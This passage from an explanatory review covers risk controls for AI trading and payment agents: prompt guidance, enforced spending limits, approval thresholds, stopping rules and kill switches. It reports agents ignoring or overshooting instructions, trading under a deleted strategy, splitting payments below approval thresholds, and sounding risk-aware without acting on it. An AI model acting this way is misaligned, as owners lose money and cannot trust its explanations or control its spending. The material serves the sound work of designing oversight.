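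All six models lost money on Kalshi, with losses ranging from 16.0% for GLM-4.7 to 30.8% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Wang and colleagues cite this result as evidence that models ignore written risk guidance. That may be right, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how often a model broke the guidance, and a model can lose money while following it. Suppose a contract that pays $1 costs 20 cents, and a model estimates a 30% chance of a payout. The model calculates an expected gain of 10 cents and buys, as instructed. If the true chance is 15%, the purchase loses 5 cents on average. Most of the positions the models held to the end were bets on the weather, and the models were often wrong about the weather. On Polymarket, another prediction market, the same models could search for their own markets and lost an average of only 1.1% in a month.

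The size of the bets is better evidence. The largest loss on a single settled market was $124 for GPT-5.2, $368 for GLM-4.7, $500 for Grok 4.1 Fast and $928 for a pre-release version of Grok 4.20. All four models had the same guidance and starting balance, so the guidance left much of the decision about bet size to the model.

Some of the advice even invited large bets. Zhang and colleagues discuss a model that correctly gives an event a 90% chance when the contract costs 60 cents. Under the Kelly rule, the model would bet (0.9 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6), or 75%, of its balance. A model that was equally confident but wrong would also be following the advice about conviction if it bet heavily.

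The advice to review the whole portfolio did not prevent concentrated losses either. On 11 February the Grok 4.20 account fell by 9% in just over five hours, when several related positions settled against it at once.

The software enforced the coded limits by refusing to send any order that broke them. But it is unclear how much the 15% cap restrained the models. The $928 loss was about 9% of the starting balance, so no losing position that a model held to settlement had reached the cap. A count of rejected orders would show how often the models tried to exceed it. Prediction Arena shows that written guidance did not prevent heavy losses, but without that count it does not show how often the models disobeyed.

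### Stating the danger and trading anyway

The second of the two fleets that Barton and colleagues followed for their September 2026 record provides a more specific test. In the first, the tournament, every agent ran on the same model and traded 12 "memecoins", cryptocurrencies based on jokes, with real money. The second opened in June on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange. Its users created between 500 and 599 agents, of which about 100 were active at any time. Most ran on a model called Qwen3.7-Plus. Most accounts were simulated, starting with $10,000 of play money and trading at live prices, but a few users traded real money.

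These agents traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of an asset and never expire. Traders usually hold them with leverage, which means the position is larger than the money they put up. At five times leverage, $1,000 supports a $5,000 position. If the price moves against the trader by almost 20%, the $1,000 is nearly gone and the exchange liquidates the position, meaning it closes it by force. At ten times leverage, a move of almost 10% triggers liquidation.

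In the last week of the record, 15% of the fleet's active agents were ahead, compared with 53% of a sample of ordinary Hyperliquid traders. One reason for the agents' poor results was that they used the same leverage whatever they traded. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by how volatile the price had been over the previous day. The median leverage was 5.0 in every group, although prices in the most volatile group moved almost six times as much as in the least volatile.

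The engineers tried to fix this by instructing the agent to calculate and state its distance from liquidation before opening a position. This distance is how far the price could move before the exchange closed the position. Agents stated it in only 45% of entries. Those that did chose the same position sizes as those that did not, although it was reasonable to think that writing down the danger might lead them to choose smaller ones. They also suffered more liquidations, 5.8% against 1.2%.

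The last comparison is a correlation and does not show that stating the danger made trading more dangerous. All the agents were told to state the distance, and some did, but they were not randomly assigned to state it or leave it out. Barton and colleagues think that agents with aggressive strategies were more likely to state the distance, and that the strategies caused the liquidations.

Other figures in the record make this plausible. Agents that followed price trends and had their trading-frequency slider at its highest setting held only about 11% of the positions but accounted for 128 of the 205 liquidations. Trend-following agents with a lower frequency setting had no liquidations in 411 positions. If the trend-following agents at the highest setting also tended to state the distance, the gap between 5.8% and 1.2% would appear even if stating it had no effect. Position size can't explain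 the gap, because both groups chose the same sizes.

The same problem weakens the finding that stating the distance did not change position sizes. If the agents that complied were more aggressive to begin with, they might have taken even larger positions without the instruction. To settle this, the engineers would have to give the instruction in a random half of trading rounds and compare position sizes between the two halves, including rounds in which the agent was given the instruction but did not comply.

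The instruction is also unlikely to help much for a simpler reason. The distance from liquidation depends mostly on leverage, so at five times leverage it is always a little under 20%. The risk depends on how that distance compares with the asset's usual movements. In the calmest group, the hourly figures imply a typical daily move of about 1.5%, so a 20% fall in a day would be extraordinary. In the most volatile group, the typical daily move was about 8.6%, and a 20% fall would take only a bad day or two. An agent could state the distance correctly in both cases without learning which position was safer. The instruction also didn't tell the agent to act on the answer.

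Barton and colleagues conclude that the remedy belongs in the order path, the software between the model's decision and the exchange. They propose that this software automatically reduce leverage when prices become more volatile, instead of asking the model to do so, an approach they call "mechanism over exhortation". The restatement result supports this proposal, though they have yet to report a trial of the automatic adjustment. The result is weaker support for their broader claim that the machinery around the model matters more than anything in the written strategy, because agents elsewhere in their record followed written instructions closely.

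*Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) also reports a gap between what an agent writes and what it does. Harmless feedback with no real content could make a trading agent sound more aware of risk, and false warnings could make it too conservative. An owner who reads an agent's explanations to check that it is being careful could therefore be reassured without good reason.

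### Changing the words and nothing else

The tournament study published in April 2026 has better evidence on cause and effect because the engineers tested different prompts on the same situations. It also specifies which controls were written and which were enforced.

The enforced controls included a maximum trade size, which the owner could set from 5% to 100% of the available money. Software also checked the balance, restricted the agent to approved tokens, and rejected trades too far from the expected price. The agent could swap tokens but could not withdraw money or change its own settings. Owners could pause the agent or sell everything. About 99.9% of the transactions that passed the checks went through, but that figure leaves out the orders the checks rejected, so it doesn't measure how well the model followed its instructions.

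By contrast, the five sliders had large effects, even though they were prompt-level rules that the software turned into text in the prompt. Agents spent about 2% of their available money on a purchase with the trade-size slider at its lowest setting and about 95% at its highest. The share of rounds in which an agent traded rose from 2.8% at the lowest activity setting to 16.8% at the highest.

Getting the sliders to work took a lot of testing. Before launch, the engineers replayed 3,000 recorded situations, keeping the market, the holdings and the owner's settings the same while they changed the prompt. They also ran groups of about 2,000 test agents over many rounds. The main results before launch were:

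| Change to the prompt | What the engineers measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved a sentence about the 2.3% fee from the eighth paragraph to the first | Explanations that mention the fee | 3% | 74% |
| Set the fee beside typical daily price moves of 10–50% | Decisions not to trade that rest mainly on the fee | 32.5% | under 10% |
| Removed law-like wording and banned invented rules | Decisions to sell that cite an invented rule | 57% | 3% |
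| Explained a compensation scheme before showing the price crash that it covered | Money invested | 42.9% | 78.0% |

The first row is the clearest result because the wording, model and market all stayed the same. A warning had little effect in one place and dominated the agents' explanations in another. Changing the wording about invented rules was also effective, but the change combined several edits, so the experiment doesn't show which ones mattered.

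Agents also treated numbers in their instructions as targets. The engineers added minimum percentages, meant as loose guidance, for how often an agent at each activity level should watch without trading. Agents at the highest activity level then traded in 8.3% of rounds, less often than those at the middle level, at 10.7%. Similarly, some agents that were told to put up to 33% of their money into a token aimed for 33% and kept trading to get back to it. A written ceiling can therefore lead an agent to bet more than it otherwise would. An enforced cap avoids this if the model never sees the number, although the agent may then waste time proposing orders that fail.

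These experiments were not designed to make agents safer. The engineers often wanted the agents to trade more, and counted a rise in invested money as an improvement. Several measures also rely on another language model's reading of the agents' explanations, and an agent that stops mentioning invented rules might still make the same sales. The experiments do show that wording and order can strongly affect what an agent does, sometimes in the opposite way to what was intended.

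In the study's observational data, owners whose instructions named an exit condition or changed a specific setting finished in profit 4.2 times as often as owners who asked the agent to outperform or pick winners. Among the 87 who used the sliders and strategy form but never the chat, 41% finished in profit. But owners chose how to write their instructions, and those who think about exit conditions may be more experienced or trade less. Buying and later selling a token cost about 4.5% in fees, so trading less would have helped regardless of how well the agent understood the instructions. Barton and colleagues caution against reading these figures as proof that precise instructions cause profits.

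### Cautious characters in simulated markets

Another common way to ask for caution is to describe the agent's character, for example as an investor who dislikes risk. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions*, tested this in two existing market simulators, StockAgent and TwinMarket. They wrote five profiles ranging from high risk tolerance to high risk aversion and tried them on three types of investor in each simulator. They kept the market news and the agent's holdings the same and recorded ten decisions per profile.

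More cautious profiles generally led to smaller orders, but not reliably. In five of the six combinations of simulator and investor type, at least one step toward caution made the average order larger. For StockAgent's value investors, who look for underpriced shares, the average order rose from 0.26% of their wealth under the second most cautious profile to 2.10% under the most cautious. With only ten decisions per profile, some of these reversals could be due to chance. The agents probably ran on Qwen3-8B, the small open model used in the paper's main experiments, and larger models may be more consistent.

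In a second, larger experiment, Cao and colleagues wrote ten descriptions of each of ten levels of risk tolerance, and had an agent with each description make the same decision 50 times. Descriptions of the same level should have produced the same behaviour, but in 44% of comparisons between them, the behaviour differed by more than the agents' normal variation. Only about 5% of comparisons between two halves of one agent's decisions showed a difference that large. An owner who rewords a risk profile without meaning to change it could therefore change how the agent trades.

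Still, moving one level up or down the risk scale typically changed the decisions about four times as much as rewording the profile did. Giving the agent a number for its risk tolerance, from 0 to 0.9, worked better than describing it in words. With words, three of the nine steps up the scale failed to increase the agent's average purchase, and with numbers only one did. A formula that set the trade size without a language model had no such failures, as expected, because its designers built the ordering into it.

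Extreme descriptions, by contrast, had too strong an effect. In a market with strongly negative signals, the most aggressive character still increased its position by an average of 96 percentage points out of a possible 100. The most cautious one sold slightly in a strongly rising market. An owner who wants a careful agent probably wants it to respond to danger, but a fixed personality can make it respond less to the market.

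### Instructions that seem to work

The most reliable instructions name something that the agent sets directly in its order. In the Hyperliquid fleet, when owners named a level of leverage in their written strategy, the agents' actual leverage followed it closely, with a rank correlation of 0.84 (1 would mean that the two were ranked in exactly the same order). Owners chose these levels themselves, so this isn't an experiment, but it is hard to see why the agents would match the numbers without reading them. By contrast, an agent could comply with the instruction to state the distance from liquidation without changing its order. Following instructions doesn't make an agent prudent, though, because an agent that follows a request for twice the leverage will also follow a request for twenty times.

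Numbers caused similar trouble in the tournament, where the agents also treated them as amounts to aim for. That is useful if the owner wants exactly that amount, but a maximum belongs in code. For looser guidance, such as how often to trade, the engineers had more success with comparisons than with percentages.

Telling the model which calculation to make can also help. Lee and colleagues found that an instruction to maximise expected value narrowed the gap in bankruptcy rates between models that chose their own stakes and models with set stakes, but an instruction to maximise the final balance did not. A likely reason is that maximising expected value requires a specific calculation, which on a losing slot machine shows that the model should stop. "Maximise the balance" doesn't specify a method, so it is compatible with betting everything and hoping to win.

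The effect may not hold in markets, where the model has to estimate the odds itself. The Prediction Arena models had much the same instruction and still lost money. In a favourable game, the instruction also effectively tells the model to stake everything. Telling the model to stake a small fixed fraction of the Kelly amount would avoid that problem, but would still rely on its estimate of the odds.

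When models have good information, they can size bets sensibly without much guidance. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had three models bet fictional coins on whether other models would answer mathematics questions correctly, and told them to maximise their final balance. Bets of up to 1,000 coins were right 74% of the time, compared with 99% for bets of 40,000 or more. The pilot had only nine betting runs, and the odds were generous, since the models won even-money bets about 81% of the time.

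In the same pilot, models broke a limit without any sign of recklessness. They had two written limits, a maximum of 100,000 coins per bet and a rule that all the bets in a round could not add up to more than the balance. They kept to the first but exceeded the second by about 0.2% in three of the nine runs. Each round had 150 bets, so the models probably added them up wrong. A written instruction may be safe enough for capping a single bet when little is at stake, but a limit on the total needs software to keep count.

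Some tentative evidence supports general advice to hold back. Barton and colleagues compared prompts for the Hyperliquid fleet and found that one encouraging restraint without using numbers scored slightly better than the others, and that agents using it intervened least often. They call the result provisional and have retracted similar claims before. If it holds up, the benefit may come only from trading less, since the fleet had no advantage over the market and paid a fee on every trade. That would reduce losses without making the remaining trades safer.

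Even a good instruction protects the owner only while the agent is reading the current version. Barton and colleagues found that one agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy its owner had deleted, and was still citing it three weeks later. They attribute such cases to the agents' memory, which can keep old text after the owner removes it from the settings. An owner who withdraws a risky instruction may therefore also have to clear the agent's notes.

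## What spending limits are placed on agents, and what do they leave open?

Enforced limits differ in what they measure, and an agent can stay within one of them while losing far more than its owner expected.

### What each limit bounds

| Limit | What the software measures | What the owner can still lose |
|---|---|---|
| Stake cap | The size of one bet, order or payment | Any amount, through many small transactions |
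| Daily or monthly budget | Money paid out during the period | The whole budget, again in every period |
| Exposure cap | Money at risk in all open positions together | The whole exposure, and more if the agent rebuilds its positions after a loss |
| Loss budget | Losses minus gains during the period | About the size of the budget, again in every period |
| Separate pre-funded account | The money in the account | Everything in it, plus any top-ups |
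| Approval above a threshold | The size of one transaction | Anything below the threshold, plus whatever a person approves by mistake |

A budget suits an agent that shops, but it suits a trading agent less well, because a trading agent gets most of its money back when it sells. An agent that buys and sells the same $1,000 of shares ten times has paid out $10,000 but may have lost only the fees. Trading agents therefore need limits on exposure and losses.

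If a daily budget resets at midnight, an agent can spend the full amount at 11:59 p.m. and again two minutes later. A rolling budget prevents this by adding up the agent's spending over the previous 24 hours at every request.

Approval thresholds have a similar gap. An agent that must get approval for any payment over $500 can settle a $900 bill in two payments of $450 without asking. It may do so only because the supplier accepts instalments. To close the gap, the software has to apply the threshold to running totals as well as single payments.

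### How small bets add up

A cap on each bet slows an agent's losses but doesn't limit their total. Suppose an owner sets the cap at $70, and the agent makes 20 bets of $15 on a game where it loses 10% of each stake on average. Every bet is far below the cap, but the agent stakes $300 in total and loses $30 on average. With 200 such bets, and enough money to make them, the average loss would be $300. The cap only means that the agent needs at least five bets to stake $300.

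The other limits do, and the table shows their effect on an agent that has $300 and plans to make 20 bets of $15 on the slot machine described earlier, which pays three times the stake 30% of the time.

| Limits in force | Average loss | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| $70 stake cap | $30 | $300 |
| $70 stake cap and a $150 budget for stakes | $15 | $150 |
| $70 stake cap and a $50 loss budget | about $15 | $45 |

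At $15 a bet, the $150 budget ends the game after ten bets, even if the agent is winning. The loss budget blocks any bet that could take the total loss past $50, so it stops the agent once it is $45 down. This ends about 72% of games early. The two limits save the same amount on average, but the loss budget protects much better against a bad run.

This calculation assumes that the software checks the loss budget before each bet. If it stops the agent only after losses reach $50, an agent that is $45 down can lose another $15 bet and end up $60 down. Losses can exceed the budget by almost a full stake, so with bets of up to $70 they could approach $120. A stake cap is therefore worth having alongside a loss budget.

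An agent that never chooses to stop playing a losing game will eventually lose its full $45 loss budget, after 30 bets on average. If the budget resets every day, the agent can lose $45 a day, or $1,350 in a 30-day month, until the owner's money runs out. A second loss budget covering the whole month would prevent that. Owners should plan for agents that keep betting, since the models in the slot-machine tests nearly always bet again after their first loss, however tight the cap.

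### Checking a payment before it leaves

Software that enforces spending limits usually works through four steps:

1. It reads the amount, currency and recipient from the payment itself, because the agent's description of the payment could be wrong.
2. It adds up what the agent has already committed in the current period.
3. It adds the new payment and compares the result with each limit.
4. It allows the payment, refuses it or asks a person.

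*AESP* (Wang, 2026) sets out a detailed protocol for agents that pay in cryptocurrency. Its software makes eight checks in a fixed order: the size of the payment, the time of day, the recipient, the blockchain, the type of operation, whether the agent has paid under this policy before, the balance that would remain, and the daily, weekly and monthly budgets. A sample policy allows up to 100 units per payment, 500 a day, 2,000 a week and 5,000 a month, to ten approved addresses between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. If a payment fails any check, the software asks the owner to approve it, and the request expires if the owner doesn't answer within 30 minutes.

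The second of the four steps is easy to get wrong because some payments are still in progress when the next request arrives. Suppose the daily budget is $100 and the agent has spent $80. It requests two payments of $15 at almost the same time. If the software counts only completed payments, each request appears to bring the total to only $95, so the software approves both and the agent spends $110. To prevent this, the software must reserve the first $15 as soon as it approves the payment. The second request then brings the total to $110, so the software rejects it.

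AESP checks the budget and reserves the money in a single step, without processing any other request in between. It releases the reservation only if the software fails to sign the payment. Once a signed payment has left the software, the reservation stays, even if the payment seems not to have gone through, because the agent could still send it later. Trading agents need the same protection for orders waiting at an exchange. Ten buy orders of $500 each spend nothing while they wait, but one sharp fall in the price could trigger them all.

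*APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents that pay for online data, with a limit of $10 per request and $100 a day. The software checks the budget in a separate step before settling a payment, and it counts only payments that have already settled. Two simultaneous requests could therefore both pass the check, even if together they exceed the daily limit. None of the paper's six test scenarios covers this case.

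*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan et al., 2026) describes the budgets that PayPal sets for its staff's use of AI models. The software typically issues a warning at 90% of the budget and blocks requests at 100%, but it records the cost of a request only after the model has responded, so requests already under way can push someone over the limit. Overspending in this way does little harm when each request is cheap, but it would be dangerous for an agent making large payments.

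PayPal's system lets administrators run a new budget in "shadow mode", which records whom the budget would have blocked without blocking anyone. Owners of agents could use the same method to see how often a proposed limit would interrupt an agent's ordinary work.

Even careful spending checks can leave gaps. AESP keeps a separate budget for each currency, so an agent with a 500-unit daily limit in each of three currencies can spend 500 units of each in a day. An owner can also give an agent several policies, and the software allows a payment if any one of them permits it. However, an agent can't get around its budget by creating a helper agent, because the helper's spending also counts against the first agent's budget.

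This protection works only if the agent has no other way to pay. Wang states that it fails entirely if the agent can reach the signing software directly. The agent must also not be able to edit the records of past spending. To raise a budget, the owner must provide a fingerprint or face scan. Wang has planned a test with 1,500 artificial payment requests but has not yet published results.

### What the tests of payment limits show

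Uddin and colleagues tested their system with a script that sent it the same requests with the limits on and off. They reported spending of $400 with the limits and $550 without. The difference came from two scenarios in which the requests added up to more than the $100 daily budget. The script requested 20 payments of $10 in one and 15 in the other. With the limits on, spending stopped at $100 in both.

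The 27% saving therefore depends on how many requests the script sent, and would have been larger with a longer series. The test shows that the software stops at the limit when requests arrive one at a time, but not whether limits change an agent's behaviour, because no language model took part. The limit also blocked half the payments in the scenario meant to represent normal use.

Spending limits can miss duplicate payments. If a connection fails before an agent receives confirmation of a payment, the agent may send it again even if the first one went through. Both payments could be within every limit. APEX attaches a reference number to each payment and returns the original result if the same number arrives twice. In the same tests, this worked in all ten attempts.

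### Deciding what a person should approve

Payment limits can also take account of how suspicious a payment looks. Mavračić (2025), in *Policy Cards*, proposes a file that sets out what an agent may do in a form that software can read. An example for a bank's payments assistant includes these three rules:

| Outcome | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Allow | The customer has passed identity checks, the risk score is below 0.70, the device is trusted, there is no sanctions match, the amount is at most 2,000, and the recipient is not new |
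| Ask a person | The risk score is 0.70 or more, or the payment is for at least 1,000 to a new recipient, or the device or location looks suspicious, or the recipient's name partly matches a sanctions list |
| Deny | The customer has not passed identity checks, or there is a sanctions match, a suspected money-laundering account or a sign of tampering |

These rules don't cover every payment. For example, none applies to a low-risk payment of 500 to a new recipient or 3,000 to a familiar one, so the result depends on the software's default. AESP sends anything its policies don't permit to the owner, which is the safer choice.

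The rules also don't limit the total an agent can spend. The card includes a detector that flags more than three payments in an hour, but an agent making exactly three payments of 2,000 every hour to familiar recipients could move 144,000 in a day without being flagged. A bank would presumably have other controls, but the example shows that even a detailed set of rules can lack a simple budget.

Mavračić suggests that either separate software or the agent itself could apply a policy card. If the agent applies it, even the rules for denying payments become prompt-level rules. Mavračić checks that the example cards are complete and consistent, but doesn't test whether an agent obeys them.

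Asking a person to approve payments can also fail as a safeguard. Wang warns that an owner who receives, say, 50 requests in half an hour may begin approving them without looking, and AESP has no feature to prevent this. The risk is greater because AESP's spending checks never refuse a payment outright. The owner gets the same kind of approval request on their phone whether a payment is slightly over the limit or a thousand times over it. A second, higher limit that routine approval cannot override would protect a tired owner from the worst mistakes.

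### Limits in consumer products

The agent products that Robinhood (2026) launched in May rely mainly on keeping the agent's money separate. For trading, a customer opens a dedicated account, and the agent can use only the money deposited there. The customer gets a notification of every trade and can disconnect the agent at any time. Robinhood says in its launch statement that agents will show customers an order in advance "when appropriate", but it doesn't mention a cap on trade size or a daily loss budget. The deposit is therefore the main limit on what the customer can lose.

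With Robinhood's credit card for agents, the agent gets its own virtual card and has no access to the main card number. Only the customer can change the virtual card's spending limit. The customer can also set monthly limits and require their own approval for every purchase.

The deposit might not be enough to limit losses on options, but according to Wang and Saxena, the tool that Robinhood's agents use to place options orders does not allow orders with unlimited losses. An agent can still commit the account to buying shares for well above their eventual value, but only if the account holds enough cash to pay for them. The agent asks for approval of each order unless the customer tells it not to.

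Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, offers finer control over trading. Finder's comparison of consumer products, *What happens to your money* (2026), reports that Coinbase for Agents uses an isolated account in which the customer can limit the total capital, the permitted assets and the size of each trade. A customer could deposit $5,000 but stop the agent from spending it all on one purchase. With only a separate account, the customer would have to deposit less to limit the size of a mistake.

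### An accidental gift of an entire holding

A separate account can also come to hold much more than its owner put in. In February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a cryptocurrency wallet containing $50,000 and the goal of turning it into $1 million. Strangers then created a cryptocurrency named after the agent and sent its wallet 5% of the supply. Two days after the launch, a user of the social network X asked the agent for a small donation, supposedly for an uncle's medical treatment. The agent tried to send about $300 worth of the new tokens but sent all of them, about 53 million.

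Reports disagree about the size of the loss. The agent put it at about a quarter of a million dollars, and the news site ForkLog gives a similar figure. At the market price, the tokens were worth about $441,000, but the recipient sold them within 15 minutes for about $40,000, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*. The sale probably brought in so much less because few people were trading the token, so a sale that large pushed the price down.

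Finder and an OECD incident database entry, *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), both describe the error as the misreading of a plain-language instruction. Pash's own technical account, as SolanaFloor reports it, gives a different cause. The agent's software had crashed, and after the restart the agent had no memory of the tokens it already owned. It bought a small amount to give away, checked its balance, treated everything there as the new purchase, and sent it all.

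This explanation is more specific and comes from the person who built the agent. It also means that the agent had the right intention but was mistaken about what it owned, so a clearer request from the stranger, or a better reading of it, would not have prevented the loss.

A cap of $500 on each transfer would have stopped the gift at any of the three valuations. But the cap would have had to cover the new tokens, which did not exist when Pash set up the wallet. An owner might well set a limit only for the currency they deposited. AESP therefore sends any payment in a currency without a limit to the owner for approval. A loss budget checked only after each payment would not have prevented the loss, because the agent lost everything in one transfer and could not reverse it.

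*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes compensation for cases in which prevention fails. The company providing an agent promises that the agent will keep to certain rules, such as a maximum payment or a total spending limit, and sets money aside in advance. If a user reports a violation, an independent party checks the record of the agent's actions, and a confirmed violation triggers an automatic payment.

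In tests on three sets of general agent tasks, the system found a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. This rose to 79.8% when Hua and colleagues changed the agents' software to record permissions and important actions in a standard form. Spending limits should be among the easier rules to check because the software already records the amounts, but the published totals do not show how often the system caught spending violations. The compensation is a fixed sum that the company sets beforehand, so it could be far smaller than the loss. The user receives nothing if an agent loses money within its limits, because the agent has broken no promise.

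### When the size of an order hides the risk

In the transactions discussed so far, an agent could lose no more than it put in. With options, it can lose more. Someone who sells a put option receives a fee and must buy 100 shares at a fixed price if the option's buyer demands it, even if the shares have become worthless.

Traders can limit this risk by buying a second option as protection. In an example from Wang and Saxena, a trader sells a put with a fixed price of $100 a share and buys one with a fixed price of $95. The trader receives $1 a share more for the first than the second costs, or $100 in total. The worst outcomes are:

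- **With both options:** the trader buys 100 shares at $100 and sells them at $95, losing $500. After the $100 fee, the loss is $400.
- **Without the protective option:** the trader buys 100 worthless shares for $10,000. After the same $100 fee, the loss is $9,900.

The second loss is about 25 times the first, but a simple limit may allow both positions. Each position sells one contract, so a cap on the number of contracts sold allows both. Each also brings in money at the start, so a cap on spending allows both too. Leaving out the protective option would bring in a larger fee, which makes the dangerous order look more attractive to an agent that judges trades by their immediate income.

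A better limit would cap the most that the position could lose. This isn't hard to calculate for options on the same share that expire on the same day, because a graph of the profit or loss against the share price is made of straight lines that change direction only at the options' fixed prices. The software therefore needs to calculate the profit or loss only at a share price of zero and at each fixed price, then check whether the loss keeps growing above the highest fixed price. If it does, as when a trader sells a call option without owning the shares, the possible loss is unlimited and the software should refuse the order.

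The software also has to check what the whole account would look like after the order. Suppose an agent correctly buys both options in the example and later decides to sell the protective one. That sale raises the possible loss from $400 to nearly $9,900, but the order looks harmless on its own because it sells something the agent owns and brings in money.

In their October 2026 audit of 26 AI agents for options trading, Wang and Saxena found that only 4 of the 22 that can place orders calculate the maximum loss and enforce a limit on it before trading, although 10 enforce some kind of limit outside the model. Of all 26, 13 can reach an unlimited loss, including 6 of the 8 that brokers provide.

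Wang and Saxena picked nine of the systems to cover a range of designs, so the audit is not a random sample. Without those nine, 11 of 17 systems can lose an unlimited amount, a higher proportion than in the full audit. They also relied on public documents and code, so some systems may have undisclosed safeguards. On the published evidence, at least 6 of the 10 systems with an outside limit enforce it but do not cap how much an order could lose.

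## When should an agent be made to stop, and does stopping it contain the loss?

A limit on orders acts before money is at risk, while a stopping rule acts after a loss or a sudden fall in prices suggests that something has gone wrong. Some stopping rules sell what the account holds, and others only prevent new orders. This difference matters a great deal when many agents hold the same shares.

| Rule | Trigger | Effect | What can still go wrong |
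|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-loss | One position has lost a set amount | Software sells the position | The price can jump past the stop, and the agent can buy again at once |
| Drawdown halt | The account has fallen a set share below its peak | Software blocks new orders | Open positions can keep losing |
| Pause after repeated losses | A set number of trades in a row have lost money | Software blocks new orders for a set time | One huge loss doesn't trigger it |
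| Market-shock halt | Prices move unusually fast, whatever the agent's own results | Software blocks new orders and cancels waiting ones | Harmless price moves can trigger it |
| Manual kill switch | A person decides | The agent loses its permission to trade | Nobody may be watching |

No one seems to have tested pauses after repeated losses on language-model agents. Chance alone would trigger such pauses often. An agent that wins 45% of its trades can be profitable if its wins are larger than its losses, but over 100 trades it should still have about seven runs of three or more losses. A pause may also do less for a model than for a person, who can calm down in an hour. A model that reads the same record of losses after the pause has much the same reasons to act as before, unless prices have changed.

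The manual kill switch is the simplest of these rules, and European law already requires firms that trade by algorithm to have one. Its weakness is that large losses can build up before a person uses it. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes how faulty software at Knight Capital, an American broker, sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes in 2012 while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. A manual switch is therefore a useful backup to automatic rules but a poor substitute for them.

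### How a drawdown halt works

If W is the account's current value and W_max is the highest value it has reached, the drawdown is

D = (W_max − W) / W_max

A drawdown halt protects past gains as well as the original deposit. If an account starts with $10,000, grows to $12,500 and then falls back to $10,000, its drawdown from the peak is $2,500 / $12,500, or 20%. A halt set at 20% would then block new orders, even though the owner has lost none of the deposit. A $2,000 loss budget counted from the deposit would let the account fall to $8,000, a drawdown of 36%.

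The owner can still lose more than 20%. If the account holds $6,000 in shares when the halt begins, and those shares fall by another 30%, the account drops to $8,200 and the drawdown reaches 34%. The owner could avoid this by having the software sell everything at 20%, but selling in a hurry may fetch a poor price, and the account would miss any recovery.

### Who may restart the agent

Once a halted account holds only cash, its value can't rise. Its drawdown therefore stays at 20%, and the halt lasts until someone changes the threshold or resets the peak.

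If the restart resets the peak to the account's current value, the agent may lose another 20% before it is halted again. After three halts, the account in the example would have fallen from $12,500 to $10,000, $8,000 and then $6,400, losing almost half its value although the software never recorded a drawdown above 20%. An owner can prevent this by adding a limit that restarts don't reset, such as a minimum balance.

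An agent that has been stopped should not be able to restart itself. *AllPath* (2026) describes a trading agent that reviews its results every day and proposes changes to its own strategy. Its software does not let these changes alter the settings that define how much the agent may do without approval. If the software can't interpret the agent's output, it passes the decision to a person instead of guessing.

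Wang and Saxena recommend a fuller procedure after a crash. The operator freezes trading, saves a copy of the agent's memory, and replays the day with corrected data to find out what misled it. The agent then restarts with less borrowing and stricter requirements for each trade. The advice is sensible, but they did not test it. Of the 15 published trading agents whose designs they rated, seven could adapt to past results in some way, but none had a recovery procedure triggered by a crash.

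### Why an agent's own stopping point is weak

An agent can revise a stopping point it chose, as the models in the slot-machine tests did when they raised their targets during play. *AllPath* gives a trading example in which the agent proposed raising its stop, the price at which it would sell a falling holding, from $140 to $150 to limit the loss sooner. That change was cautious, but an agent allowed to make it alone could also lower the stop to $130 when the shares approached $140. A sensible compromise would let the agent tighten a stop freely but require a person's approval to loosen one.

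A stop also fails if the model isn't running when the price reaches the stop level. Wang and Saxena timed TradingAgents, a popular open-source design in which several model-driven "analysts" debate each trade, and found that one decision took more than four minutes even in the fastest configuration. Ordinary software can compare a price with a threshold in a fraction of a second.

The model also needs an accurate record of what it holds. *LiveOption* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) had language models trade options on replayed market data from 2025. One test hid the account's current holdings and balance from three models trading options that expired the same day. The average maximum drawdown rose from 4.4% to 12.4%, and it rose for each model, although they made only about half as many trades. An agent that loses track of its holdings can't reliably apply its own stop, but a broker's software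 still has the correct figures.

However, there is little evidence that agents trading live accounts abandon their stops. Barton and colleagues found that agents stated a stop and a profit target in about 83% of entries, and that none dropped its plan in 131 exits. The agents' exits still did worse than a fixed rule that sold after a 2% loss or a 4% gain, by an average of 0.39% per position. About 60% of the rule's advantage came from preventing disastrous losses. On the 205 positions that the exchange forcibly closed, the rule would have saved about seven percentage points each.

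Barton and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a stop-loss can reduce an agent's losses, because they compared different exits for the same positions. The best of the 16 exit rules they tried still lost about 0.1% per position, though the margin of error included a small profit. The study therefore doesn't show that stops make an agent profitable.

Wang and Saxena found that none of the 15 published designs they rated described a way to halt trading without waiting for a language model to respond. Six partly addressed containing losses, but none described complete automatic limits. The ratings cover only what the papers describe, so a running system might have controls that its paper doesn't mention.

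For seven of the designs, Wang and Saxena could also check the released code, and none of it enforced a stop-loss or a position limit outside the model. In TradingAgents, the stop-loss was a field the model filled in as part of its report. FinAgent had a stop-loss strategy that its main program never used. The paper on QuantAgent described a stop-loss and a separate risk-management agent, but the released code had neither. All seven were research prototypes that could not send orders to a broker, so nobody had lost money because of the missing controls. Anyone connecting one to a real account would need to add them first.

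### A design with five coded checks

Wang and colleagues built five coded checks into their betting agent, Raven-Agent. These checks show how stopping rules and spending limits can support each other. The thresholds in the following example are invented.

Suppose the account has $1,000, and the owner allows $50 per trade, $100 per event and $300 across all open positions. The software sells any position whose value has fallen to half its cost, and it blocks new positions once the drawdown reaches 20%.

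- **Trade cap and stop-loss:** The agent spends $50 on 125 contracts at 40 cents each. If the price slides to 20 cents, the position is worth $25 and the software sells it. But a contract can drop from 40 cents to nothing the moment the result is known, leaving no chance to sell. The stop-loss then fails, and only the trade cap keeps the loss to $50.
- **Event cap:** The agent wants to make three $50 bets that the oil price will stay below $100, $105 and $110. One jump in the price could sink all three, so the software rejects the third.
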